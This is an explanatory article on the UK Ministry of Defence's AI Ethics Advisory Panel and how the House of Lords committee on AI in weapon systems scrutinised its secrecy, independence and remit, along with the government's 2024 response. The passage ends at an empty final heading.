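# The UK Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel and the House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems

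## The panel and the Lords inquiry

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel was a group of officials and outside experts that advised the ministry on the ethical use of artificial intelligence. It first met in March 2021. In 2023 a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, examined the panel as part of an inquiry into AI in weapon systems. In its report, *Proceed with Caution* (1 December 2023), the committee called for the panel to work more openly and to advise on a wider range of subjects. The British campaign group Drone Wars UK reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

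The inquiry arose from concern about autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets with little or no further human action. The UK has no official definition of them, which the committee called surprising, according to *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary of the committee's report. The panel's remit was much broader than weapons. The ministry wanted ethical guidance for every use of AI, including office software, and the panel could formally advise on all of it. But it had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, and much of the later argument concerns this gap between its remit and its actual role.

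### The terms of reference

The Ministry of Defence wrote the panel's terms of reference, which state its purpose, membership and rules on disclosure, long before the panel met. The file is dated 6 April 2020 in the list of papers attached to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023), while the ministry gives 2021 as the year it established the panel. The ministry had help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that worked on trustworthy uses of data and AI. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes the two organisations as working at the same time on a set of ethical principles, a panel to give outside advice and scrutiny, and a way of putting the principles into practice.

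The terms of reference follow much the same plan. The Ministry of Defence undertook to write and maintain ethical principles, build a framework for applying them, and set up suitable governance. The panel would provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on all three. It could not make decisions and was not one of the ministry's formal boards, so the ministry did not have to act on its advice.

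The Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, was to chair the panel and to remain responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics. Outside members therefore advised an official, who decided what to pass on to ministers. Four other officials held seats because of their jobs: the Chief Scientific Adviser, the Director General for Security Policy, the Director for Strategy, and the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for Military Strategy and Operations. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team inside the ministry, acted as secretariat, preparing the briefing and keeping the minutes. The unit had also drafted the ethical principles, so much of what the panel read came from the team whose work it was scrutinising.

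Everyone else joined by invitation. The terms call for experts on AI, military ethics, the technology industry, human rights and defence, but include no application process or fixed length of service. The panel would meet formally no more than once a quarter, and members would get their papers at least 48 hours ahead. The ministry asked them to spend about two hours a quarter in meetings and to comment on drafts in between.

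The ministry would make the panel's membership public. It would record minutes but not publish them, although anyone could request them under freedom of information law, subject to exemptions. Members had to declare conflicts of interest before taking part, and the ministry promised to publish those declarations alongside other information about the panel. The Permanent Secretary would judge whether a conflict was serious enough to keep someone off the panel. Outside members could talk in general terms about AI in defence, but they could not reveal discussions that the ministry had not already made public, or share its papers without permission.

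A member who thought the panel too secretive could do little more than say so at a meeting. Outsiders could get the panel's records only through a freedom of information request, and Drone Wars UK made one. In August 2023 it published the terms of reference and the records of the panel's first five meetings, which the ministry had partly redacted. The ministry had left the terms out of its 2022 policy paper, so before Drone Wars UK published them, outsiders could not easily read even the rule that kept the minutes private.

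### The first meeting

Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then Permanent Secretary, chaired the panel's meeting on 1 March 2021 and told members that he would soon leave to become National Security Adviser. The minutes, among the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* papers, list fifteen attendees, excluding supporting staff. Five were officials: Lovegrove, Professor Dame Angela McLean (the Chief Scientific Adviser), Dominic Wilson (security policy), Kata Escott (strategy) and Lieutenant General Doug Chalmers.

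The other ten came from outside the ministry, and five of them were academics. Dapo Akande directed the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict; Mariarosaria Taddeo, also at Oxford, worked on digital ethics; Peter Lee at Portsmouth and David Whetham at King's College London taught military ethics; and Gopal Ramchurn ran a research hub on autonomous systems at Southampton. Three worked in companies: Nick Colosimo at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, Darrell Jaya-Ratnam at DIEM Analytics, and Tabitha Goldstaub, the founder of CognitionX, who also chaired the government's AI Council. Merel Ekelhof was on exchange at the US military's Joint AI Center. Richard Moyes, the only campaigner, came from Article 36, an organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

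This mixture later drew objections in the Lords, partly because some panel members had commercial or research ties to defence. The outsiders changed much more slowly than the officials. All ten were still on the list in June 2022, and all but Akande were on the list that the Ministry of Defence drew up after a meeting in January 2024.

Lovegrove told the meeting that he intended the panel to be a permanent source of scrutiny. Chris Moore-Bick, the official who presented the ministry's work, asked for honest and open advice and invited members to suggest topics. He expected the panel to meet frequently at first and then quarterly. He said the ministry would disclose the panel's existence and membership at some later point, after consulting the members. The ministry published their names in June 2022, fifteen months after the meeting.

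Most of the discussion was about the draft ethical principles, then headed humanity, accountability, explainability and understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Two members, Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam, found the humanity principle unclear and too close to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Ekelhof wanted it to mention military necessity. Taddeo objected that the accountability principle conflated two different things, since moral responsibility should underpin accountability. Moyes and Ekelhof wanted accountability separated from human control, and Ekelhof also asked for a reference to the whole life of a system, from design onwards.

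Several of these points reappear in the text that the ministry published. Humanity became "human-centricity", with a mention of military necessity, accountability became "responsibility", and the document refers to the system's lifecycle throughout. But human control remained part of the responsibility principle. This is decent evidence that the ministry listened to some of the panel's advice, but it doesn't prove that the panel made the difference. The ministry and CDEI were consulting more than a hundred other people at the same time, any of whom might have raised the same points.

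### The 2022 policy paper

The panel met twice more, on 26 March and 7 October 2021, before the ministry published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. Alongside the strategy came a policy statement, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), with the finished principles in its first annex. They apply to all military uses of AI, "from battlespace to back office", and sit on top of existing law without replacing it. There are five:

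- **Human-centricity:** the ministry must assess how an AI system affects people, for good and ill, throughout the system's life.
- **Responsibility:** identifiable humans must answer for what a system does, and the means by which they control it must be clear.
- **Understanding:** the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those in charge of a system must act to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias and harm.
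- **Reliability:** a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Under the third of these, the ministry also promised to be as transparent as national security allowed about its systems, how it intended to use them, and its processes for getting good results from them. Critics of the panel's secrecy would cite this promise against the ministry.

A second, one-page annex dealt with the panel. For most readers it was the main public account of the panel until the freedom of information release. The ministry now described the panel as an "informal advisory board" to the Second Permanent Secretary, its second most senior civil servant, who had taken over responsibility for AI ethics. Laurence Lee held that post and chaired the panel. The ministry said it had appointed members for their expertise in AI development, AI ethics, military ethics and international law, and listed them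 by name and job. The annex included no declarations of interest, despite the undertaking in the terms of reference, though readers could infer some connections from the job titles.

The annex also contained the two statements that members of the Lords would later pick up. One was that the panel had met three times, which matches the dates in the released papers. Three meetings in fifteen months is less than one a quarter, and the pace didn't improve, with the fourth meeting in July 2022 and the fifth in April 2023.

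The other concerned what those meetings had left out. The ministry wrote that the panel had played no part in making its policy on lethal autonomous weapons or its policy on AI safety. Safety in this sense mostly means preventing accidents and malfunctions, for which the ministry already had a regulator, the Defence Safety Authority. The omission of weapons is harder to explain. The panel's terms of reference did not exclude the subject, and Moore-Bick had told the first meeting that the ethics work was linked to the United Nations talks on such weapons in Geneva. In a third annex, on lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry described its approach as "driven by the AI Ethical principles", which the panel had helped to shape.

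### The Lords committee

The idea of an inquiry came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI. Each year the House of Lords sets up a few temporary "special inquiry" committees, each of which studies one subject for about a year. The House of Lords Liaison Committee, which chooses the subjects, received twenty proposals for 2023 and recommended four. Its *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) suggested that this inquiry consider, among other questions, whether the ministry's policy statement was an adequate ethical safeguard for AI in weapons. It also credited the panel with scrutinising the ministry's "uses of AI". This overstated the panel's role, because the annex gave it the job of scrutinising the ministry's approach, which meant draft policy far more than systems in service.

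The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. The motion gave it thirteen members and a deadline of 30 November, and allowed it to send for people, papers and records, appoint specialist advisers and publish the evidence it took. Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes the official record of debates, has the full text of the motion.

A select committee can question witnesses in public and make recommendations, but it cannot give the ministry orders or change the terms of reference of a ministry panel. The government replies in writing, normally within two months, and may reject any recommendation. The House can then debate the report, as it did on 19 April 2024 on a non-binding motion to "take note" of it. A committee can still draw publicity to an issue and put a department in the awkward position of having to explain itself on the record.

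Lord Lisvane, who belonged to no party, chaired the committee. He had been Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official, and said at one hearing that he had spent six years in the 1980s as clerk to the Commons Defence Committee. Among the members, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour Defence Secretary, pressed hardest on who sat on the ethics panel and what they had advised, and the Bishop of Coventry asked how much influence they had. Other members included Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces, and Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former Conservative defence minister who openly wanted the forces to adopt AI. In the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2024), Lord Houghton declared advisory roles with three companies interested in AI for defence. Professor Dame Muffy Calder of Glasgow University and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute advised the committee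 as outside specialists.

Drone Wars UK, which gave evidence to the inquiry, thought that the committee's members came entirely from the political and military establishment and that some struggled with the technology. Such a group was unlikely to oppose new weapons on principle, so its criticisms of the ministry are hard to attribute to hostility.

The committee issued its call for evidence on 6 March 2023 (Solicitors Journal, *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*, 2023) and began hearings the same month. Drone Wars UK counted 35 witnesses heard in person and nearly 70 written submissions. Lisvane wrote in PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare* that contributors included AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, people from industry, and retired soldiers and civil servants.

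Two hearings bear directly on the panel. Taddeo appeared on 27 April, eight days after the panel's fifth meeting, and Browne questioned her specifically as a panel member. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he had the 2022 annex in front of him and could find nothing about what the panel had discussed. On 7 September, James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, gave evidence for the ministry with Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes and Paul Lincoln. Lincoln was by then Second Permanent Secretary, the post whose holder chaired the panel. The AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) records him telling the hearing that he had overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the AI strategy. By then the panel's minutes, which had gaps, had been on Drone Wars UK's website for about two weeks.

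## What witnesses told the committee and what it recommended

Three of the panel's outside members gave evidence to the committee in 2023: Mariarosaria Taddeo on 27 April, Gopal Ramchurn on 25 May and Richard Moyes on 8 June. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 June contains Moyes's evidence. At Taddeo's hearing, Lord Browne asked how the panel worked. She defended the ministry on several points, which makes her criticisms harder to dismiss.

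### The exchange of 27 April 2023

Taddeo gave evidence alongside Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Verity Coyle of Amnesty International. The peers asked about the advisory panel near the end of the morning, in Questions 61 and 62 of the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 27 April.

Browne first discussed the ministry's 2022 annex, which seemed to him to contradict itself. It described the panel as advising on policy for the safe and responsible use of AI, but as having no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. He was more interested in the membership. He called it a "hybrid panel" and said that some members had obvious interests, some came from industry, and the academics might have interests that nobody could see.

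He asked what qualified a person to join the panel, how Taddeo had become a member, and whether anyone had asked about her interests. He also asked whether the ministry or the government paid for the research of any academics on the panel, how often it had met, and what it had advised, though he cared less about who had said what. Finally, he asked whether she was comfortable, as an ethicist, sitting on a body whose advice would bear on whether British society could tolerate these weapons. Lord Lisvane reminded the witnesses that parliamentary privilege, the legal protection for evidence to Parliament, covered whatever they said, and Taddeo replied that she hoped not to use it.

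She said she had played no part in selecting the members but had "a clear, but not secret, conflict of interest", because the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, funded part of her work. She had introduced herself that morning as a Dstl ethics fellow at the Turing Institute, where Blanchard also held a Dstl fellowship. She did not say how the ministry had chosen her or whether it had asked about her interests, but she told Browne that these were very good questions and that the ministry should answer them.

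She was more willing to defend the panel's mixed membership. The panel dealt with matters on which people had legitimate but conflicting interests, so she thought all of those interests needed to be represented, provided that the membership was balanced and the discussion free. She thought this panel's discussions were free. She said that without such a panel, defence organisations tended to reduce ethics to safety and security measures, or to leave it to practitioners who might not know how to weigh one value against another. She agreed with Browne about openness, saying that the ministry could improve the panel's processes, notes and records, and that this came up "whenever we meet".

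One of her remarks is ambiguous. "This discussion is one hour and a half", she said, adding that even with many well-prepared experts in the room, they had not scratched the surface of many issues. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* treats this as a comment on the panel's effectiveness, which would mean its meetings lasted ninety minutes. She more likely meant the Lords hearing, which began at ten and which Lisvane hoped to finish by half past eleven. The ministry had scheduled two hours for the panel's meeting eight days earlier. If all five meetings up to then lasted that long, the members had spent only about ten hours together in just over two years.

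The Bishop of Coventry asked what power the panel's members had and how seriously the ministry took them. He said some written submissions had praised the panel and the principles but added that the ministry still needed to turn good intentions into practice. Taddeo said the ministry gave the members drafts, such as the principles, to comment on. She said her own comments were often about wording, and that the ministry had taken the feedback "very seriously".

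The panel had not discussed autonomous weapon systems. Taddeo saw no contradiction in this, because the ministry had convened the members specifically to advise on the principles. In her view, leaving weapons out had also kept the subject from dominating a wider debate, in which other uses of AI raised equally severe ethical problems. The panel might still discuss weapons later.

She compared the ministry's principles to those of a constitution, which are general, written in plain language and sometimes in conflict with one another. In her view, practitioners working alone might turn them into simple operational measures and miss the cases where one principle has to give way to another, so a board with outside expertise should lead the work of applying them. She also called for "a panel with a stick" that could veto or review operations, and said that this was not the existing panel's job.

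Browne asked the witnesses a narrower question, which was whether an independent and transparent body would be useful if it reviewed how the ministry applied its principles and reported its findings. Taddeo and Blanchard said yes. Coyle, whose job was to advise Amnesty on military matters, said that Amnesty would always value transparency. But ten months after the ministry had announced the panel, she said she had no information about what it had discussed or planned to do, and she could not say whether it was any good.

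### Four complaints

The exchange treated four complaints as one: that the panel worked in secret, was not independent of the ministry, did not deal with weapons, and had no power. These need different remedies. If the ministry published the panel's minutes in full, it could still choose the members, and even a panel of the ministry's strongest critics might never be asked to consider weapons.

The case against secrecy was strong because some of the panel's own members wanted to work openly. When Drone Wars UK published the panel's papers in August 2023, it reported that independent members had repeatedly pressed for this. It singled out the October 2021 meeting, where members had shown "a refreshing commitment to transparency". Its account fits what Taddeo told the Lords.

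The Ministry of Defence's minutes of the April 2023 meeting give weaker support. The only unredacted remark about the panel's own openness came from Peter Lee, the Portsmouth ethicist. He said that any annual report from the panel should include challenging voices, which would make it look less uniform but more credible. He also said that the ministry should preserve members' independence and that nobody should hold them accountable for what the ministry did. The chair agreed, and described the panel as an "independent, critical friend". Other members may have asked for more, but the ministry had redacted everything that Taddeo and Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems said in that discussion, along with the title and summary of the draft policy.

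Drone Wars UK also read slightly more into the papers than they support. It quoted a member's remark that there was no "distinct sense of a clear direction" and suggested that this hinted at frustration with slow progress. According to the minutes, the member, Moyes, was talking about how complex the subject was and how hard it was for a panel to capture, and he thought concrete case studies would help. The campaigners also saw waning commitment in the choice of chair, since a director general had led the April 2023 meeting. But the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) show that the Second Permanent Secretary returned to chair the next meeting, on 15 September.

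Their complaint that the ministry moved slowly is better supported. Thirty months after members first discussed the principles, the ministry had published neither the governance arrangements nor a framework for applying the principles, while its work on AI systems continued.

The narrow remit was easier to defend in 2021 than in 2023. While the ministry was still drafting its principles, it made some sense to stop weapons from crowding out other topics. That reason no longer applied once the principles were finished and were supposed to drive the ministry's weapons policy.

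Keeping AI safety policy away from the panel also had a drawback. Darrell Jaya-Ratnam told the April 2023 meeting that the military already had good processes for using new systems safely and ethically. But people could use a system unethically even if it met every safety requirement, and he asked whether the ministry's assurance requirements failed to cover this.

Independence is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The ministry invited the members, chaired the meetings and wrote the papers. At the April 2023 meeting, six outside members sat with nine people from the ministry, three of whom were unnamed legal and policy staff. Research funding makes independence harder still to judge. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 25 May, Ramchurn told the committee that defence potentially funded most AI research. He said researchers who worked with defence companies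 always faced a conflict, because a tool that did not look like part of a weapon could still have a second use. The Bishop of Coventry, who chaired that day, introduced him as a Southampton professor and did not mention his seat on the panel, although the ministry had published his name eleven months earlier.

If Ramchurn is roughly right about the funding, a rule against defence money would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. That makes it more important to know who pays whom, and for someone other than the ministry to choose the members.

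Witnesses proposed oversight bodies with quite different powers. Browne's would review what the ministry had done and report to the public, while Taddeo's could veto an operation. Someone would have to answer for the consequences of a veto, and Taddeo did not explain how giving that power to an outside body would fit with ministers' accountability to Parliament for what the armed forces do. Nor did she say who would appoint the body or at what stage it would intervene. Browne's proposal avoids most of these difficulties because it leaves the decision with ministers. The panel had discussed a related idea in October 2021, when it considered whether an independent board should carry out AI assurance (checks that systems meet the required standards) within the ministry.

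Ramchurn's main recommendation was for the government to fund a body "with the authority to have these conversations". He agreed with Browne, who had just cited bioethics, where research into the ethics of a new technology developed alongside it and eventually led to regulators. Ramchurn wanted a council that would bring together engineers, lawyers, philosophers and the public, work alongside the ministry, and take the debate away from what he saw as scaremongering in the media. He said a small group of people could not decide which autonomous systems the country should allow. He proposed the council as a forum for public debate and did not ask for it to have a veto.

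Ramchurn was also concerned that new principles might interfere with existing military practice and deprive the forces of an advantage, so he thought the ministry should add them to what was already in place. One member had made a similar point at the panel's July 2022 meeting, arguing that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles which never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless. The campaigners are logically right, since a principle that could never change a decision would have no effect. But Ramchurn was talking about how to introduce principles without making soldiers' jobs harder, and a ministry could accept his point and still refuse to field a system that failed an ethical test.

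### Recommendations 32 and 33

The committee made two recommendations about the panel, in paragraphs 247 and 248 of *Proceed with Caution*. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) lists them as numbers 32 and 33. The UK Parliament summary highlights four proposals, on an international agreement, nuclear command, a definition of autonomous weapons and human control, but does not mention the panel.

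Recommendation 32 begins with a finding. The government had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, and the committee wrote that "we have not found this yet to be the case". It asked the government to publish five things:

- **The terms of reference.** Drone Wars UK had already put these online, so the gain was an official copy that the ministry would have to stand behind and keep up to date.
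- **The membership.** The ministry had published names and jobs in June 2022. A current list would also let outsiders see who joined and who left.
- **The agendas.** These would reveal what the ministry had put in front of the panel and, by omission, what it had not.
- **The minutes.** These come closest to answering Browne's question about what the panel had advised. The committee set no limit on redactions, and the April 2023 minutes are a reminder of how much the ministry can remove.
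- **An annual transparency report.** The recommendation leaves open who would write it, and whether it would include the dissenting voices that Lee wanted.

The ministry was already working on part of this. At the September 2023 meeting, the Second Permanent Secretary told members that the ministry wanted to publish minutes and was considering an annual transparency report. This was less than a month after the Drone Wars UK release and more than two months before the committee reported. The timing suggests that outside pressure helped, though it is impossible to separate the campaigners' effect from the inquiry's.

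Browne had asked about members' interests, including their research funding, and about the effect of the advice, but the list includes neither. Minutes can show that a member objected to a draft, but outsiders cannot tell whether the objection mattered unless the ministry also explains what it did next.

In recommendation 33, the committee asked the government to expand the panel's remit "immediately". The committee wanted the panel to review how the ministry applied its ethical principles in armed conflict, and to cover the ethics of developing and using AI in autonomous weapon systems. The second change would address the complaint about remit by ending the exclusion of weapons.

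The request for a review of practice is the bolder one, because the panel had mostly commented on drafts until then, and reviewing armed conflict would mean looking at what the forces had done. Taddeo had told the committee that the panel was not responsible for applying the principles and should not be, because it was only advisory. The committee wanted the existing panel to do a version of the reviewing job that she wanted a stronger body to do. This was quicker than setting up a new institution, but the reviewers would still work under a ministry chair, and the ministry could ignore their findings. They would also need access to secret information to review operations, and the recommendation does not mention this.

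The two recommendations on the panel deal with its openness and remit. Neither includes an outside chair, a veto or any duty on the ministry to follow the panel's advice. The committee looked to Parliament to put pressure on the ministry. In Recommendation 34, it called for select committees to have enough parliamentary time and information to scrutinise policy on AI, and warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". This is the conventional British approach, and a reasonable one, since Parliament, unlike a group of advisers, can hold a minister to account. Publishing the panel's minutes would also help Parliament do this. The committee wrote, in a passage quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), that Parliament's capacity for oversight depends on the information available to it. Drone Wars UK welcomed both recommendations on the panel as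 measures it had long wanted.

### Publication and independence

At the April 2023 meeting, Taddeo presented research on how to interpret AI ethics principles. According to the published minutes, Dstl had commissioned it to provide the approach and evidence "needed to underpin the MOD's policy making", and Jaya-Ratnam endorsed her approach. This raises a question about independence, because a member of the body that scrutinised the ministry's policy was presenting work that the ministry had paid for to help make that policy.

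This need not be improper. It is natural to commission an outside expert who knows the subject well, and the minutes disclose who did so. But the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) records that officials told the first meeting that members would need to state conflicts of interest upfront and might have to leave for part of a discussion. The legible parts of the April 2023 minutes contain no declaration and do not mention anyone leaving. Outsiders can learn about the funding from the minutes and ask about it, but they can't tell from them whether it affected the advice, because the ministry blacked out most of the findings and much of the discussion.

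Taddeo's evidence also counts in the panel's favour. She took research money from the ministry's laboratory and still told Parliament publicly that the panel should be more open and that the ministry needed a body able to overrule it. Her testimony does not show that the other members are independent, but fuller minutes might contain more disagreement of this kind. Recorded disagreement is probably the best evidence of independence that a panel chosen by the ministry can offer.

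The minutes would still cover only the people the ministry had invited and the drafts it had chosen to send them. To fix that, the committee would have had to recommend an outside chair, or an open appointments process with fixed terms, so that the ministry could not exclude critics or quietly drop members who annoyed it.

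## The ministry's defence and the 2024 government response

James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, and two senior colleagues argued before the committee on 7 September 2023 that the ministry relied mainly on older controls to keep weapons lawful and ethical. The panel gave outside advice in addition to those controls. The committee then asked for the panel to do more, and in February 2024 the government replied that the panel's terms already allowed this.

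### The evidence of 7 September 2023

According to the House of Lords transcript, Paul Lincoln, the panel's chair, told the peers that AI was new but the ministry's approach to it was not. The forces would put an AI weapon through the same safety case, trials and legal review as any other weapon. Cartlidge gave the example of Phalanx, a partly autonomous naval gun. A commanding officer has to judge that there is a threat and switch it on, and people have decided in advance what it may fire at. Cartlidge argued that this human involvement kept the gun within international law.

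Lord Clement-Jones could not see what role the ethical principles played if AI went through the same process as everything else. Lincoln replied that the principles dealt with the risks of AI, such as bias, while the safety and legal checks remained constant. The Bishop of Coventry then asked how the ministry put its principles into practice, and whether it needed help. Cartlidge answered by describing Ukrainian civilians, including a builder and a couple of teachers, whom he had seen training on Salisbury Plain before they went back to trench warfare. He thought the ministry had an ethical duty to arm people like them and to stay ahead of its adversaries. This was a serious argument for having good weapons, but it did not answer the bishop's question, which he had to ask again.

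Lincoln answered the second time, saying that the ministry was writing a joint service publication, a rulebook for all the armed forces. It would require developers to build the principles into their systems, analyse the hazards and have the results verified. The bishop asked whether the ethics panel, or a similar body, might help to check that all this was coherent. Lincoln replied, "I am sure we can reflect on that, Lord Bishop." This was the closest anyone came that morning to proposing the wider role that the committee later recommended.

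The committee discussed the panel for only a few minutes. Cartlidge had tried to raise it earlier, pointing out that its chairman was sitting next to him, but Clement-Jones told him they would come to it. When they did, Lincoln said the ministry had set up the panel on its own initiative, and that the panel had met five times and would meet again the following week. Its members came from defence, industry and academia, and included critics of government policy.

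Lord Browne, who had pressed Taddeo about panel members' interests in April, had by then left for a debate in the chamber. Nobody asked Lincoln how the ministry chose panel members, what interests they had declared or what officials did with their advice. Lord Lisvane asked for the details in writing.

Cartlidge replied to him in *Letter from James Cartlidge MP Minister of State for Defence Procurement* (2023), which the committee published on 16 November. Officials later summarised the letter for the panel, as recorded in the minutes of its January meeting, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024). The ministry had told the committee that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. It was exploring whether to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes, and potentially an annual transparency report.

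Two weeks later the committee asked for those same four things, plus the agendas, and wrote that it had not yet found transparency and challenge to be central. The ministry had already suggested most of Recommendation 32 as options, and the committee turned them into a public demand that required a formal answer. The January minutes wrongly place the Lords' recommendation before the letter, "earlier last year".

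### The panel in September and January

The panel met on 15 September, eight days after the hearing. Lincoln told members that interest in their work was growing and that the ministry wanted to publish minutes. According to the ministry's minutes, those present agreed to do so for future meetings and to work towards a transparency report. The agreement did not cover the five earlier meetings, whose redacted records Drone Wars UK had already put online.

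Most of that meeting was about how the ethical principles were applied in practice. CDEI had held workshops with three of the ministry's AI projects, whose subjects were intelligence and surveillance, command and control, and predicting where the forces might redeploy their personnel. All three teams said they were using AI to help people make better decisions and that they took the ethical risks seriously. CDEI found that existing processes covered some principles well but that others needed specific attention. It recommended clearer guidance on when in a project to consider ethics.

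Panel members thought workshops could guard against "ethics washing" in a way that checklists alone might not. They also worried that knowledge of a system's risks could get lost when the development team hands it over to its operational users.

This was closer to scrutiny of real systems than anything in the panel's earlier minutes. But as the minutes describe them, all three were research and development projects and none was a weapon. Autonomous weapons came up only under "any other business", when members noted that several countries wanted the UN Secretary-General to seek views on regulating them.

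The Lords committee had published its report by the next meeting, on 25 January 2024. Lincoln told members that the ministry's response was going through clearance and would appear shortly, then invited comments on the inquiry. The minutes do not indicate that members had seen the draft response. Of the three outside members who had given evidence to the committee, Taddeo attended, but Richard Moyes and Gopal Ramchurn did not.

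In its comments, the panel found the committee's attention to transparency helpful and said the ministry should publish as much detail as it could. It was impressed by the committee's engagement with the subject and thought more work was needed on what meaningful human control looks like in systems with different degrees of autonomy. It also complained that public discussion too often made the issues seem binary.

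Another comment was that the Lords' message, "proceed with caution", mirrored the ministry's own approach. The government response ends with the same phrase. The minutes do not attribute any of these remarks, and five of the ten members present, including the chair, were officials or serving officers. An outside member may have come up with the comment, or an official may have been repeating a line from the draft.

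Peter Lee then presented a university project on drones that would help medics prioritise wounded soldiers in the first ten minutes after an injury. His team was writing an ethics checklist to complete at regular intervals. Members discussed whether medics under pressure would trust the machine too readily.

Chris Moore-Bick ended by discussing the panel's future. Taddeo had proposed a method for an ethics board with more decision-making power than the panel had. The board would set how far each use of AI must satisfy each ethical requirement, depending on the size of the risk. Moore-Bick called this a useful vision and said the ministry was considering what it could learn from it. He offered more modest options: a transparency report, a wider range of case studies, and chances for members to advise on the work of the Defence AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI across the forces. Members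 agreed that this would be a useful way forward.

### What the government accepted

The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), published on 21 February, discusses the panel mainly in paragraphs 32 to 34. In paragraph 32, the government first "accepts that we have more to do", then says that a review of the panel's role was already under way. It did not say whether it accepted the committee's finding about transparency and challenge, but went on to call the UK a leading nation on both.

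| The committee asked for | The government replied |
|---|---|
| Terms of reference and membership | It would publish both "shortly" |
| Minutes | It would "shortly" publish those of six past meetings |
| Agendas | No answer |
| An annual transparency report | It was examining options for "regular" reporting |
| Review of how the principles are applied in armed conflict | Already within the panel's terms of reference |
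| Advice on the ethics of AI in autonomous weapons | Already within the panel's terms of reference |

The most valuable promise was to publish the minutes of past meetings. It reversed the terms of reference, which said officials would record minutes but not publish them. As recently as August 2023, Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) had reported that the ministry refused to release them. Attendees at the September meeting had also agreed to publish future minutes, but the government did not repeat that commitment in its response.

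The other commitments were looser. The government promised "regular" rather than "annual" reports, and did not say when the first would appear or who would write it. It was also examining how far "an independent expert function" could consider sensitive uses of AI in defence. Outsiders cannot review a secret system unless someone shows it to them, a problem the committee had not dealt with. But the government did not say whether the "function" would be the panel, a part of it or something new.

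In paragraph 33, the government defended the panel's record, crediting it with being "instrumental" in developing the ethical principles, with advising on the Defence AI Strategy, and with reviewing draft policy and real case studies. The minutes broadly support this, although they contain far more about the principles than about the strategy.

The government also mentions the panel in paragraph 15, where it responds to a separate recommendation to engage the public on autonomous weapons. It said the ministry does not usually consult or poll the public but had made significant efforts to understand different views on these weapons, including through the panel. The panel is an odd example, because twenty months earlier the ministry had written that it had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

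### Was the wider remit already there?

The government responded to Recommendation 33 that the panel needed no new remit. It quoted the terms of reference, under which the panel advises on "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks" for ethical AI in defence. The government was right that these terms allowed the panel to discuss autonomous weapons. They contain no exception for weapons, and the Ministry of Defence wrote the quoted words long before the Lords inquiry.

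The ministry asked the panel to discuss something much narrower. Officials brought draft principles to the first two meetings, and at the second, on 26 March 2021, they added a CDEI paper on ethical risks and examples of how the principles might apply. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes of that meeting, members debated whether the examples should also include back-office systems.

At the third meeting, in October 2021, officials reported growing interest in autonomous weapons from the public and Parliament. They promised to review the material on these weapons in the forthcoming policy paper, according to the Ministry of Defence minutes. Part of the preceding discussion is blacked out, so it is unclear whether members wanted more on weapons, less, or something different. The published paper included an annex on the subject.

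Panel members discussed autonomous weapons in July 2022, although Taddeo's evidence gave the committee the impression that they had not. One member thought the UK's position in the UN talks was cautious and therefore not world-leading. Moyes argued that setting international norms would give industry more certainty and the UK a geopolitical advantage. But the panel was commenting on a policy that the ministry had already published the month before.

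The 2022 annex and the 2024 response are therefore compatible. The panel could advise on autonomous weapons, but the ministry had not involved it in making policy on them. Under the government's reading, officials could have met half of Recommendation 33 by putting autonomous weapons on the agenda of the panel's next meeting. The government said the recommendation "aligns with our thinking" but gave no date for such a discussion, although the committee had asked for the change "immediately". The government's reading did help critics in one way, because it made it harder for the ministry to argue that weapons were outside the panel's remit.

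The other half of the recommendation, that the panel review how the ministry applied its principles in armed conflict, fits the terms less well. A panel that advises on principles, policies and frameworks can judge whether the rules are good, but checking what a unit did with a targeting system on a particular day is a different job. The government seems to have partly recognised this, since it wrote in the same paragraph that it was still examining whether independent experts could look at sensitive cases at all. A review of armed conflict would consist largely of such cases, so it is hard to see how the panel could already have had that role in practice.

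### An "independent expert panel"

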